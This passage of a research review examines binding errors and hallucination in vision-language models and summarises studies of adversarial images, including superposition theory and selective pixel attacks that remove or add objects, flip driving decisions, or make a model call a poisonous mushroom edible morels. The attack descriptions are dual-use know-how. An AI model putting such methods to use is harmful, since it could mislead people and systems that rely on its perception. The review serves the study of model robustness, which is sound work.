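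The hard negatives seem to have contributed little. LLaVA-1.5 scored 51.3% overall on CompHall when trained only on the correct answers, and 51.5% with the hard negatives added. These results provide little support for the idea that training a model to reject swapped features improves binding in general.

### Why POPE says little about binding

POPE, a widely used hallucination benchmark from 2023, consists of questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" Half the questions name an object that is present and half name one that is absent. In the *random* version, the absent objects are chosen at random. The *popular* version uses objects common in the dataset, and the *adversarial* version uses objects that often appear with those in the image, such as a fork when the image shows a plate.

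Swapping the colours of a red square and a blue circle changes none of the answers to these questions, so a model could get a perfect score without representing which features belong together. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 82% to 87% on POPE but only about 30% on CompHall's spatial and counting questions under the first prompt.

A wrong answer on POPE could still come from misbinding if the object itself is a combination of features. For example, a model might report a zebra after seeing a horse and a striped awning. But POPE does not record what else in the image might explain the error. Object hallucinations can also have different causes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* that models paid more attention to certain uninformative background tokens when they named objects that weren't there.

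The hard-negative study also tested for a direct link between binding and object hallucination. For each of 200 photographs, it compared accuracy on CompHall with how often LLaVA-1.5 gave wrong answers about which objects were present. The correlation was about −0.05, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.19 to 0.09. This makes a strong link unlikely, although each photograph had only a few questions. The test measured only object hallucinations, so misbinding could still be linked to attribute hallucinations.

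Changes in POPE scores can also reflect a model's general tendency to say "yes". After the hard-negative training, LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 62% of the adversarial questions, up from 43%, and its accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points. The model affirmed absent objects more often, but these results don't show whether it bound features better or worse.

### Where the errors enter

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the parts of LLaVA separately in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. To test the language model, they replaced the image with a written list of what was in it. The list named the objects for POPE, and it also gave their attributes and relations for questions about those.

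| Question | LLaVA-7B, image | LLaVA-7B, text | LLaVA-13B, image | LLaVA-13B, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object present (random POPE) | 87% | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Attribute | 65% | 68% | 56% | 75% |
| Relation | 68% | 63% | 56% | 84% |

Jing and colleagues conclude that hallucinations come mainly from the image encoder or the projector. This is reasonable for the presence of objects, since the language models made almost no errors once they had a correct list. It is less convincing for attributes. Poor vision cannot explain why the smaller model still got about a third of the attribute questions wrong when the text stated the objects' properties, or why it did worse on relations with the text than with the image.

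In a test of the encoder, CLIP chose between a true and a false description of each image. It was right 83% to 87% of the time about objects, but only 62% about attributes and 60% about relations. However, the probing studies showed that CLIP can fail at matching captions even when its vectors contain the right pairings. On random POPE, LLaVA-13B scored eight percentage points higher than CLIP, although it receives images only through CLIP's encoder.

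Probes trained to classify ImageNet images were 72.0% accurate on the vectors before the projector and 70.8% accurate on the vectors after it, so the projector preserved most of the information about what kind of object was in the image. But the test used classification datasets with one main object per image, so it does not show whether the projector preserves which features belong to which object in scenes with several objects.

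### Counting the different kinds of hallucination

It is hard to find out how common each kind of hallucination is. *HalLoc* has 155,953 examples with labels for individual words, and its captions contain 24,037 object, 17,608 attribute and 9,192 relation hallucinations. But Park and colleagues had GPT-4 insert false statements into correct texts, so these proportions reflect how they built the dataset rather than how often VLMs make such errors.

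The researchers created 15,524 of their 159,612 false answers by borrowing a property from another object in the image, for example by taking "glass" from a window and applying it to a shelf. Their design also determined that share, so it doesn't show that about a tenth of hallucinations are binding errors.

Datasets of real model output have a different limitation, which is that their labels don't separate misbinding from other errors. *HalDec-Bench* (2026) sorts errors in generated captions into seven types, including objects, attributes, numbers and relations, but has no type for giving one object a property that belongs to another. In *ZINA* (2025), annotators are told to mark "blue" if a caption mentions a blue apple and the apple isn't blue, but they aren't asked whether something else in the image is blue. *GLSim* (2025) focuses on object hallucinations partly because there are no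 comprehensive benchmarks for word-by-word detection of the other kinds in free-form descriptions.

### The closest available estimate

In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring the share of errors due to misbinding. They collected 524 photographs with groups of three to six objects of the same kind, such as a row of cars, and labelled each object's colour (for people, the colour of their upper clothing). They wrote 9,580 questions and counted a wrong answer as misbinding if it matched the colour or position of another object in the group.

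By this measure, misbinding accounted for 29% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's wrong answers and 75% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's, with the other five models in between. Across all questions, Gemini misbound on 5.8% and LLaVA on 34%.

These shares probably overstate misbinding. Some questions ask where the red car is, and nearly every wrong position in a row of cars belongs to another car, so a wrong answer usually counts as misbinding. On the 4,261 questions that ask for a colour, the share falls to between 25% and 66% of wrong answers. Even there, mistaking dark blue for black counts as misbinding if another car is black.

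A second experiment helps to estimate how often such coincidences happen. Xu and colleagues cropped each photograph closely around the object in question and asked for its colour again. They still counted how often the wrong answer matched another object in the original group, even though the crop had removed most of the neighbours. All figures in the table are shares of the colour questions:

| Model | Wrong, full photo | Matches another object, full photo | Matches another object, crop |
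|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.1% | 34.3% | 15.2% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 37.8% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 36.0% | 20.6% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.4% | 14.6% | 12.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 30.1% | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.5% | 7.2% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 25.8% | 8.9% | 10.0% |

If the matches in the crops are coincidences, only the difference between the last two columns is due to the neighbours. For LLaVA-1.5, that difference is 19.1 percentage points, or 37% of its wrong answers, compared with 28% for MiniCPM and 14% for LLaVA-OneVision. For Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, the difference is too small to distinguish from zero, and the two commercial models had more matches with the crops. All seven models still got 28% to 33% of the questions wrong when shown the crops, so many errors had little to do with neighbouring objects.

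The subtraction could give an estimate that is too high or too low. Cropping also removes the need to find "the third car from the left", so some of LLaVA's improvement may come from no longer picking the wrong car. But a crop can still include part of an overlapping neighbour, and cropping can introduce new errors by removing useful context. The estimate of almost zero for InternVL3 is probably too low, because misbinding fell from 14.0% to 9.7% of all questions when the model had to list every object and its colour before answering.

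Where the wrong colours came from also suggests that some of the errors are real confusions between objects. When a wrong colour matched another object, that object was next to the target 77% to 85% of the time. Picking one of the other objects at random would have given a neighbour about 60% of the time, on average over the objects in the benchmark. This baseline is high because most groups had only three members, and questions about an object's neighbour would raise it somewhat.

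Xu and colleagues chose photographs of several similar objects and tested only short answers about colour and position, so their figures cannot be applied to ordinary photographs or long descriptions. There seems to be no reliable estimate of the share of all VLM hallucinations that are binding errors. For colour questions about groups of similar objects, the cropping results suggest the share ranges from close to zero in some models to about a third in LLaVA-1.5.

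## Feature interference as an explanation of adversarial images

Interference between objects explains some of the mistakes VLMs make on ordinary photographs. Several researchers have proposed that interference between features explains why tiny deliberate changes to an image can fool a network. Features interfere when a network stores more of them than it has dimensions (superposition). Most of the evidence comes from toy models and from classifiers that sort images into fixed classes, so it is uncertain how far the explanation applies to VLMs.

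### Five features in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When features often occurred together, the network stored the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

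The features, A to E, are vectors of length one, each 72° from the next. To read out a feature, the network multiplies the stored vector by that feature's vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products. A feature present alone has a readout of 1. It also adds 0.31 (the cosine of 72°) to the readouts of its two neighbours and −0.81 (the cosine of 144°) to those of the other two.

| Features present | A | B | C | D | E |
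|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| B and E | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.19 |

If only B is present, a threshold of 0.5 suppresses the false signals at A and C. If B and E are both present, their contributions to A add up to 0.62, so A appears to be present when it is not, while B and E fall below the threshold and appear absent. No other threshold would solve this, because B plus E is the same vector as A at 62% strength.

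Such errors are rare if features are rare. If each feature is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, B and E appear together in 1% of inputs. But an attacker can deliberately produce the combinations that cause errors.

An attacker can also spread a change over many features. Suppose 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and the attacker can raise any feature by at most 0.06. Raising only the target adds 0.06 to its readout, while raising all 101 features adds 0.06 + 100 × 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.66, enough to pass the threshold. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that this happens at every layer of a network, with errors from one layer feeding into the next.

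### The best attack on a toy classifier

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy classifier for which the best attack can be calculated. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the right answer was the class with the most evidence. The network passed this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes. Because the researchers could recompute the right answer after any change to the input, they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer while the right answer stayed the same.

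Let $\mathbf{v}_i$ be the direction in which the network stores evidence for class *i*. To make the network answer *t* instead of *s*, the best change to the evidence for class *i* is

$$\delta_i \propto \mathbf{v}_i\cdot(\mathbf{v}_t-\mathbf{v}_s).$$

If every class has its own dimension, the attack raises the evidence for *t*, lowers the evidence for *s* by the same amount and doesn't affect the other classes. In the pentagon, an attack from A to B lowers the evidence for A by 0.69 and raises it for B by 0.69, but it also raises it for C by 1.12 and lowers it for E by 1.12. The biggest changes are therefore to C and E, which are neither the original answer nor the new one, and this may be why adversarial changes look like meaningless noise.

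Stevinson and colleagues compared the attacks predicted by the formula with those found by projected gradient descent, a standard method that repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the network's error while staying within the budget. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This agreement is weak evidence for superposition, because in a linear network the formula gives the steepest direction from one answer to another whether or not the classes overlap.

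Their control experiments are more convincing. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network stored each class separately, and 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack. The table shows the share of answers that stayed correct under attack as the researchers packed in more classes:

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer with 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
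| Layer with 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes alone does not explain the decline. With eight classes in two dimensions, 11% of answers stayed correct, compared with 87% for ten classes in five dimensions.

### Correlated data and attacks that transfer

Sparse data make it possible for features to share dimensions, and correlations in the data influence which features overlap. Features that often occur together would also interfere often, so training tends to arrange them in ways that reduce this. Stevinson and colleagues trained toy models on independent classes, on classes that occurred in pairs, and on classes arranged in a circle so that neighbours often occurred together. They then compared models that differed only in their random starting weights. The similarity figures are for six classes in two dimensions:

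| Training data | Similarity of geometry between models | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Independent classes | 0.18 | 5% |
| Pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Circle | 0.92 | 98% |

Stronger correlations between features left fewer good ways to arrange their directions, so separately trained models became more alike and were vulnerable to the same attacks. Rotating all of a model's feature directions together doesn't affect this, because the best attack depends only on the angles between them.

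However, the toy model's design almost guarantees this result. The angles between classes determine nearly everything the network computes, so two models with the same angles are nearly the same model, and any theory of adversarial images would predict that they share attacks.

The geometry also predicts which classes an attack will affect. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes left the evidence for that class unchanged. In image classifiers, the directions for similar classes, such as cats and dogs, tended to be closer together, and this pattern recurred across training runs. The experiments show which classes an attack pushes up or down, but not which classes are easiest to attack.

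### Image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues next trained vision transformers, the type of network in many VLM image encoders, to classify small photographs. They inserted a narrow layer before the final classification step and varied its width. One attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also pushed it towards "ship" and away from "horse".

For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the pixel change pushed towards each class. They correlated these values with those predicted from the overlap between class directions, excluding the original and new classes. The last two rows show the CIFAR-10 models' accuracy on photographs before and after an attack with a budget of 2/255.

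| Dimensions per class | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Correlation, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Correlation, Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy, unaltered | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy, attacked | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

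The correlations rise as the layer narrows, as the theory predicts, but the highest one is weaker evidence for the theory than it appears. For CIFAR-10, the narrowest layer has only two dimensions, and a successful attack has to move the image's vector at least partly towards the new class and away from the old one. If the class directions are evenly spaced, random movements that meet this condition would give an average correlation of roughly 0.6.

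The accuracy figures are a bigger problem for the theory as a general explanation. Widening the layer reduced the average overlap between CIFAR-10 classes from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 percentage points. Attacks reduced accuracy by 75 points in the widest model and by 46 in the narrowest. Stevinson and colleagues treat the nearly constant accuracy under attack as evidence that lack of capacity is not the only cause of vulnerability. The same result also suggests that overlap in the final layer affects what an attack looks like more than whether it succeeds. Features could still interfere in earlier layers, which these measurements did not cover.

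Similar patterns can arise without a narrow layer. In a CIFAR-10 model, stronger weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. But when the researchers started from a model pretrained on millions of photographs, accuracy was close to 100% and the order of the class directions varied randomly between runs. The consistent geometry in the smaller experiments may therefore be less common in models with extensive pretraining, such as VLM encoders.

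### Experiments in both directions

Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition and robustness affect each other. Their toy models compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstructed them. The researchers changed the amount of superposition by varying how often features occurred, and measured how much an attack could increase the reconstruction error. Across 30 models, vulnerability rose with the number of features stored per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 for one type of attack.

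They also trained toy models on an equal mix of ordinary and adversarial inputs. At the same level of sparsity, these models stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary models and were more robust. In one comparison, an ordinary model had about twice as much average interference as a robust one.

The amount of superposition only partly explained how vulnerable models were. Vulnerability dipped when models stored features in opposite pairs, where an active feature lowers its partner's readout instead of raising it. Models trained on adversarial inputs were also often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, which Gorton and Lewis attribute to differences in how the features overlap.

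Gorton and Lewis could test only whether changing robustness affects superposition in ResNet18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, because there is no established way to change superposition directly in a real network. They trained versions of the classifier to resist attacks of different strengths, then compared them using *sparse autoencoders*, networks that try to reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of active features. Reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust classifiers, which they take as a sign of less superposition.

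Projected gradient descent also activated more features, raising the average number active in the last stage of the classifier from 126 for ordinary images to 351 for altered ones. In the first layer, the average rose only from 36 to 40. A simpler, single-step attack raised the last-stage average only to 128. The results for projected gradient descent are consistent with interference building up across layers, but other mechanisms could also disturb many features at once.

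The reconstruction result is also indirect evidence, because a layer whose activations vary in fewer directions could be easier to reconstruct even if its features overlapped just as much. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also cautions that untested confounds limit what this measure shows about the number of features and their interference.

A different measure gave mixed results. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculated the share $p_i$ of total activation that belonged to each autoencoder feature, and from these shares the effective number of features:

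$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i}.$$

Four equally active features give *F* = 4, but if one accounts for 97% of the activation and the others for 1% each, *F* is only about 1.2. Dividing *F* by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition.

Training on adversarial images raised the number of effective features in some cases and lowered it in others. The number as much as doubled for tasks with two classes and fell by up to 60% for tasks with ten. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deeper ones. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity can become more robust by adding features, while networks with too little capacity for their task have to drop some.

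This contradicts the idea that networks become robust only by reducing superposition. It may still be consistent with Gorton and Lewis's result for ResNet18, because ImageNet is a much harder task and might leave the network little spare capacity. Both studies rely on sparse autoencoders, whose results depend on how researchers train them, so neither directly counts the features in a real network.

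### Fragile features

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) summarises an older explanation, proposed by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, that classifiers learn to rely partly on patterns that are useful for ordinary images but do not survive small changes. For example, a faint texture might be typical of cats, but an attacker could add it to a photograph of a dog without anyone noticing.

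An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports the view that adversarial changes contain features useful for classification. They altered images towards a wrong class, labelled them with that class and used them to train a new model, which then correctly classified ordinary images. If the model learned to recognise cats from dogs that were altered to pass as cats and labelled "cat", the alterations must have included something that helps to identify cats. The experiment also fits Gorton and Lewis's interpretation, in which attacks activate interfering combinations of useful features.

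The explanations differ on what makes a feature fragile. In the older account, a feature is fragile because a small change can destroy the pattern itself. Stevinson and colleagues argue that fragility also depends on how the network stores the feature, so the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another. Both explanations could be true. Fragile patterns add to the number of features a network stores, which can increase superposition.

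Elimadi tested this connection in a toy model with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. After training on adversarial inputs, the model dropped all 70 weak features and kept the 30 strong ones. A model trained normally kept all 100 at two of the four sparsity levels. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by removing fragile features.

The choice of numbers made this outcome likely. A weak feature's value could not exceed 0.2, while the attack could change the input by a total of about 1 or more, enough to overwhelm any weak feature. The result illustrates how the two explanations could fit together, but it does not show that image classifiers drop features for this reason.

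Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. For example, a classifier might store two features in separate dimensions, so that they don't interfere. If one is a texture that changes pixel values by only a few levels out of 255, an attacker can still erase it within a budget of 8/255. Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples, but they acknowledge that their experiments cannot measure how much it contributes in real networks.

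### How superposition differs from misbinding

Superposition can make an absent feature appear to be present, while misbinding assigns a feature that is present to the wrong object. A model can have either problem without the other.

A model that only adds up features loses the pairing of colours and shapes even if each feature has its own dimension. Every feature's readout is exactly right, so this failure involves no superposition. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) calls this problem the "superposition catastrophe", with the example of a red apple and a green pear, but there "superposition" means adding several objects together, even if no features share a dimension.

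Suppose a model stores each object in a separate slot, so features cannot move between objects. Within each slot, the model uses the pentagon to store five surface properties, with A for furry, B for striped and E for shiny. If the square is striped and shiny, the model reads it as furry, even if nothing in the image has fur. This error cannot be misbinding, because it would also occur if the square were the only object.

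*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) also distinguishes composition from superposition. A compositional code can use one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, without superposition. A dense code can represent 16 coloured shapes as different on–off patterns across four neurons. This code uses superposition, but it doesn't represent colour and shape separately, so they can't be recombined. Real networks can mix the two strategies, although Olah argues that they compete for the same capacity.

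A single wrong answer may not be enough to tell a binding error from interference between codes. In a dense code, a red square might be 1100 and a blue circle 0011, so a scene containing both activates all four neurons. If 1111 is also the code for a blue square, the model will seem to have swapped colours, although it doesn't represent blue separately from shape. If 1111 is instead the code for a green triangle, the answer will contain two features that are not in the scene. Distinguishing the two problems would therefore take many scenes and a correction for guessing.

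### A study of superposition and feature confusion

In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) looked for a link between superposition and binding errors in CLIP's image encoder. They used 500 images, each with one to five coloured shapes, and examined which of 16 colours, shapes and positions activated individual neurons. One neuron responded strongly to both squares and circles. For each pair of features, they calculated a superposition score from the 1,000 most selective neurons. They then compared this score with how often CLIP's image vectors fell closer to the average vector for the wrong feature.

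Pairs with higher scores were confused more often, but the correlation was weak. This measure of confusion also does not test binding, because mistaking a square for a circle is different from giving a square the circle's colour.

A more basic flaw is that the superposition score cannot measure how much two features overlap, because it is the same whether or not they share neurons. For each neuron, the score adds the share of the neuron's response that goes to the first feature and the share that goes to the second, then sums the results over all neurons. If one neuron responds only to red and another only to squares, each contributes 1, for a total of 2. If both neurons respond equally to red and squares, each contributes ½ + ½, and the total is again 2.

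Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues did not test adversarial images, and neither Stevinson and colleagues nor Gorton and Lewis tested binding. To find out whether the two weaknesses are connected, researchers would have to measure both in the same models, then strengthen binding without changing anything else and check whether the models become harder to attack.

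## Adversarial images that change one object or attribute

An attack on a VLM can reveal something about binding only if it leaves most of the model's description of the scene intact. Many attacks don't, because they move the vector for the whole image towards that of an unrelated caption. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which LLaVA first described a photograph as a black rocking chair with a fur blanket on it. After pixel changes within a budget of 8/255, it described a group of people playing frisbee in the water. The second description mentions neither the chair nor the blanket, so it can't be used to check whether the model still connects "black" with the chair.

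Selective attacks are meant to change one object or attribute and leave the rest alone. They are more informative, provided researchers also measure what stayed the same.

### Removing or adding one object

*ADVEDM* (2025) compares both kinds of attack on 1,000 COCO photographs and five open VLMs, with a budget of 8/255. The attacker had each model's image and text encoders but not its language model. One selective attack tried to make the models leave an object out of their descriptions, and the other tried to make them mention an object that wasn't there. To measure side effects, a language model listed the objects in the description before the attack (*D*) and after it (*D′*). The share of objects preserved was

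$$\frac{|D\cap D'|}{|D|}.$$

| Attack | Target changed as intended | Objects preserved |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on CLIP (whole image) | 73.9% | 19.2% |
| MF-it (whole image, towards a text) | 83.1% | 14.8% |
| MF-ii (whole image, towards another image) | 85.2% | 11.3% |
| Selective removal | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| Selective addition | 70.2% | 71.6% |

Two whole-image attacks had the highest success rates, but an attack that removes most of a description will usually remove the target too. The formula also slightly penalizes selective removal. Because *D* includes the target, removing only the target from a description of four objects scores 75%, whereas selective addition can score 100%.

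The removal attack takes the patches whose tokens best match the object's name and makes those tokens resemble the tokens of a blacked-out region, while a constraint keeps the contribution of the other patches nearly unchanged. The addition attack gives a background region the features of a new object. Without the constraint on the other patches, the share of objects preserved fell to about 35% for removal and 40% for addition. Changing one object therefore disturbs others unless the attack prevents it, perhaps because patches exchange information inside the encoder.

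The same attacks changed driving decisions. In one example, a model correctly reported a green light and a truck ahead and advised keeping a safe distance. After the removal attack, it still reported the green light but found no vehicle ahead and advised accelerating. After the addition attack, it advised braking for a pedestrian who wasn't there. Across two sets of road scenes, the selective attacks produced the intended wrong decision 72% to 81% of the time, compared with 14% to 20% for the whole-image attacks. A whole-image attack might make the model describe unrelated objects, such as a plate of fruit and a cat, which gives it no basis for a driving decision.

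These results show that a model's perception of one object can change while its perception of much of the scene stays the same. But like the questions in POPE, they concern only whether objects are present, so they don't test binding. The measure of side effects compares only lists of objects. If removing a red car made the model call a nearby grey truck red, the truck would still count as preserved. *ADVEDM* leaves changes to objects' locations and relations for later work.

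### Changing one answer

Cao and colleagues came closer to testing attributes by attacking the answer to one question about a photograph. Their method, IPGA, uses the *Q-Former*, a component that some VLMs have in place of a simple projector. The Q-Former has 32 learned queries that collect information from the patch tokens, and it passes the 32 resulting vectors to the language model. IPGA moves these vectors towards a false answer. A more selective version, IPGA-R, also keeps the vectors least related to that answer close to their original values.

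The tests used 1,065 cases from GQA, a collection of questions about photographs. Each case had a target question, a false answer written by GPT-4o, and an unrelated question about another part of the image. All five models answered both questions correctly before the attack. The table compares IPGA-R with Chain-of-Attack, an earlier method that works on vectors for the whole image. Both attacks had a budget of 8/255.

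| Model | Chain-of-Attack, false answer given | Chain-of-Attack, unrelated answer still right | IPGA-R, false answer given | IPGA-R, unrelated answer still right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 82% | 61% | 83% | 85% |
| InstructBLIP | 77% | 70% | 86% | 86% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 65% | 66% | 67% | 74% |
| LLaVA | 61% | 65% | 65% | 77% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 52% | 74% | 52% | 83% |

If 86% of InstructBLIP's target answers changed and 86% of its unrelated answers stayed correct, both must have happened on at least 72% of the images. For LLaVA-NeXT, the minimum is 36%.

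However, the unrelated questions are a lenient test of what survived, because some were yes-or-no questions, which a model can often get right by guessing. On BLIP-2, even MF-ii left 72% of unrelated answers right in this test, although it preserved only 11% of the objects in BLIP-2's descriptions in *ADVEDM*. MF-ii also had a narrower target in this test, a false answer about the same photograph, so the two percentages can't be compared directly. They still show how much an attack's apparent selectivity depends on the test.

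Commercial models were much harder to mislead. On 500 images, IPGA-R succeeded 16.6% of the time with GPT-4 and 8.2% with Gemini 2.5, and both still answered about 93% of the unrelated questions correctly. JPEG compression reduced the attack's success rate on BLIP-2 from 83% to 22%, so much of the effect depended on fine pixel detail that compression removes.

Cao and colleagues illustrate the method with a photograph of a brown house and a boy in a snowsuit, in which they aimed to make the house red. IPGA-R raised the similarity between the word "red" and the best-matching Q-Former vector, which attended to the house, from 0.18 to 0.36. The similarity for "snowsuit" hardly changed, and its vector still attended to the boy's clothing.

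This example suggests that the attack attached redness to the right place, but it shows internal similarities and attention, not a model's answers. It also tests whether the snowsuit was still represented, not whether it kept its colour. The larger experiment is also limited, because GPT-4o wrote the false answers and didn't have to use features of other objects in the photograph. A changed answer could therefore involve a colour found nowhere in the scene.

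### Value vectors and patch tokens

If patch tokens contain information from other parts of the scene, another representation might give an attacker more precise control. *V-Attack* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the value vectors in the last attention block of CLIP's image encoder. The encoder computes each value vector from a single token, before attention in that block mixes the tokens again.

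Nie and colleagues found that the final patch tokens shared a few very active dimensions with the summary token, which suggests that the patch tokens contain information about the whole scene. These dimensions stood out much less in the value vectors. In an image of a dog and a horse, the value vectors also matched the two words more strongly than the patch tokens did, with a highest similarity of 0.28 compared with 0.22 for "dog", and 0.33 compared with 0.25 for "horse". The matching regions also followed the animals more clearly.

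They also cite the higher entropy of the value vectors as evidence of richer local information. This is less convincing, because entropy here measures how evenly activation is spread, and random noise can be spread evenly too. Nie and colleagues provide better evidence by running the same attack on patch tokens and on value vectors. The attack on value vectors did better on every model they tested. This fits with Sabri and colleagues, who found that queries, keys and attention weights can separate objects better than patch tokens do.

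For the main test, GPT-4o chose a prominent object in each of 300 COCO photographs and a replacement for it, such as a cat to replace a dog. The attack had a budget of 16/255, twice that of the studies above. Across three open models and GPT-4o, V-Attack averaged 0.567 on captions and 0.560 on questions about the object, compared with 0.450 and 0.411 for the best earlier method.

An answer scored 1 if it named the replacement and not the original, 0 if it named the original and not the replacement, and 0.5 otherwise, so these average scores are not success rates. An average of 0.56 could mean that 56% of the attacks succeeded and the rest failed completely, or that 12% succeeded and the other 88% scored 0.5. In one published example, a model was supposed to mistake an elephant for a rhinoceros but called it a dinosaur in reply to all three questions, which scored 0.5.

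The attack also affected newer commercial models. On captions, it scored 0.534 with GPT-5, 0.453 with Gemini 2.5 and 0.263 with Claude 4. Reasoning did not reliably help. In one case, OpenAI's o3 examined an altered photograph of a dog for 12 seconds and still identified a cat.

V-Attack provides less evidence about the rest of the scene than IPGA does. Nie and colleagues show captions that still mention other objects, such as an apple beside a black office telephone, but they score only the attacked object. The attack also replaces an object's whole identity. If a dog becomes a cat, the model may change the animal's fur, ears and name together, and none of those features has to come from another object.

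### Attributes and identities

de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, compared changes to attributes with changes to identity. They first edited a VLM's internal image tokens without altering any pixels. For a fixed question, such as what colour an object is, they approximated the language model's answer as a linear function of the image tokens. This gave them a direction for each possible answer, which they could add to the tokens that cover an object.

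At a fixed strength, these edits made Qwen3-VL-4B give the intended colour 83.5% of the time, and results for material, shape and activity were similar. It gave the intended object name only 43.8% of the time. de Senneville and colleagues explain that identity takes up a large part of an object's visual representation, so it is harder to change. Part of the difference may also come from the scoring, which required the exact target word. Object names have many near-synonyms, so a model that answered "vehicle" instead of "car" would count as unaffected.

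De Senneville and colleagues also measured side effects at the strength where 40% of the edits succeeded. Changing a colour, material, shape or activity altered a yes-or-no answer about an unrelated attribute 4.3% of the time and the object's name 8.7% of the time. This is good evidence that a model can change one attribute of an object and keep the others, as a compositional code would allow. But they had cropped each photograph around a single object, so we can learn little from these figures about neighbouring objects.

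Two of their examples do involve neighbouring objects, in a photograph of two cats asleep on a pink couch. After an edit to selected patches, the model answered that the smaller cat was awake and running while the larger one was asleep. Another edit made it report a cat and a dog. Each edit changed the model's description of only one cat, apparently because of where the edit was. This fits the evidence that VLMs use an object's position to look up its features. However, the researchers selected the patches by hand and reported the smallest edit strength that changed the answer, so the examples don't show how often such edits work.

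They then used the same directions to alter pixels, in two demonstrations on the small open model Ministral 3 3B. In the first, a change that they describe as invisible to people made an intact dress look damaged to the model. The model no longer identified the dress as being in good condition, and its answer to a separate request about whether the dress was worth $30 mentioned visible wear. The attack also worked on larger models from the same family, which have similar image encoders. It worked regardless of how the question was worded, so it seems to have changed how the encoder represents the dress, not just one answer.

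In the second demonstration, the larger Ministral 3 14B described a fly agaric, a poisonous mushroom, as a cluster of young morels. The attack needed a larger budget than the one on the dress, and its noise was visible in the blurry parts of the photograph. This suggests that changing an attribute takes a smaller budget than changing an identity, but the two images had different subjects and targets. Along with the new identity, the model described several new attributes, including a honeycomb texture and a larger number of mushrooms. The experiments on internal tokens support the claim more strongly, despite their strict scoring.

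### Hallucination from lost attention

An altered image can also cause false descriptions without giving any object a particular new feature. *Mirage in the Eyes* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack designed around *attention sinks*, tokens that attract an unusually large share of attention from later tokens. In a VLM's answer, these are often tokens with little meaning, such as punctuation and articles. Such tokens made up as much as 73.5% of the sinks in LLaVA-1.5's answers.

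A sink can draw attention away from the image because attention weights sum to one. Suppose image tokens normally receive 60% of the attention at some point in an answer. If a sink takes half of the total and the other tokens keep their relative shares, the image gets only 30%. The model then has to rely more on its own earlier words and on what usually appears in such scenes. Wang and colleagues report that hallucinated statements generally come after a sink.

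They trace this pattern to training data, where answers often begin with a close description of the image and end with summaries or speculation. In several VLMs' answers, sentences after a sink matched the image less well than those before it. The attack alters the image so that sinks form, and it increased the number of hallucinated sentences by up to 10.90% and hallucinated words by up to 12.74%.

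The link between sinks and lost attention is plausible, but the attack doesn't isolate that link because it manipulates the model's hidden vectors as well as its attention. Later sentences may also match an image less well because they cover minor details. Still, the account shows how an adversarial image could produce false objects, attributes and relations without any exchange of features. For example, a model that describes a red car that isn't there may not have taken the red from anything in the scene.

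### Written words in a scene

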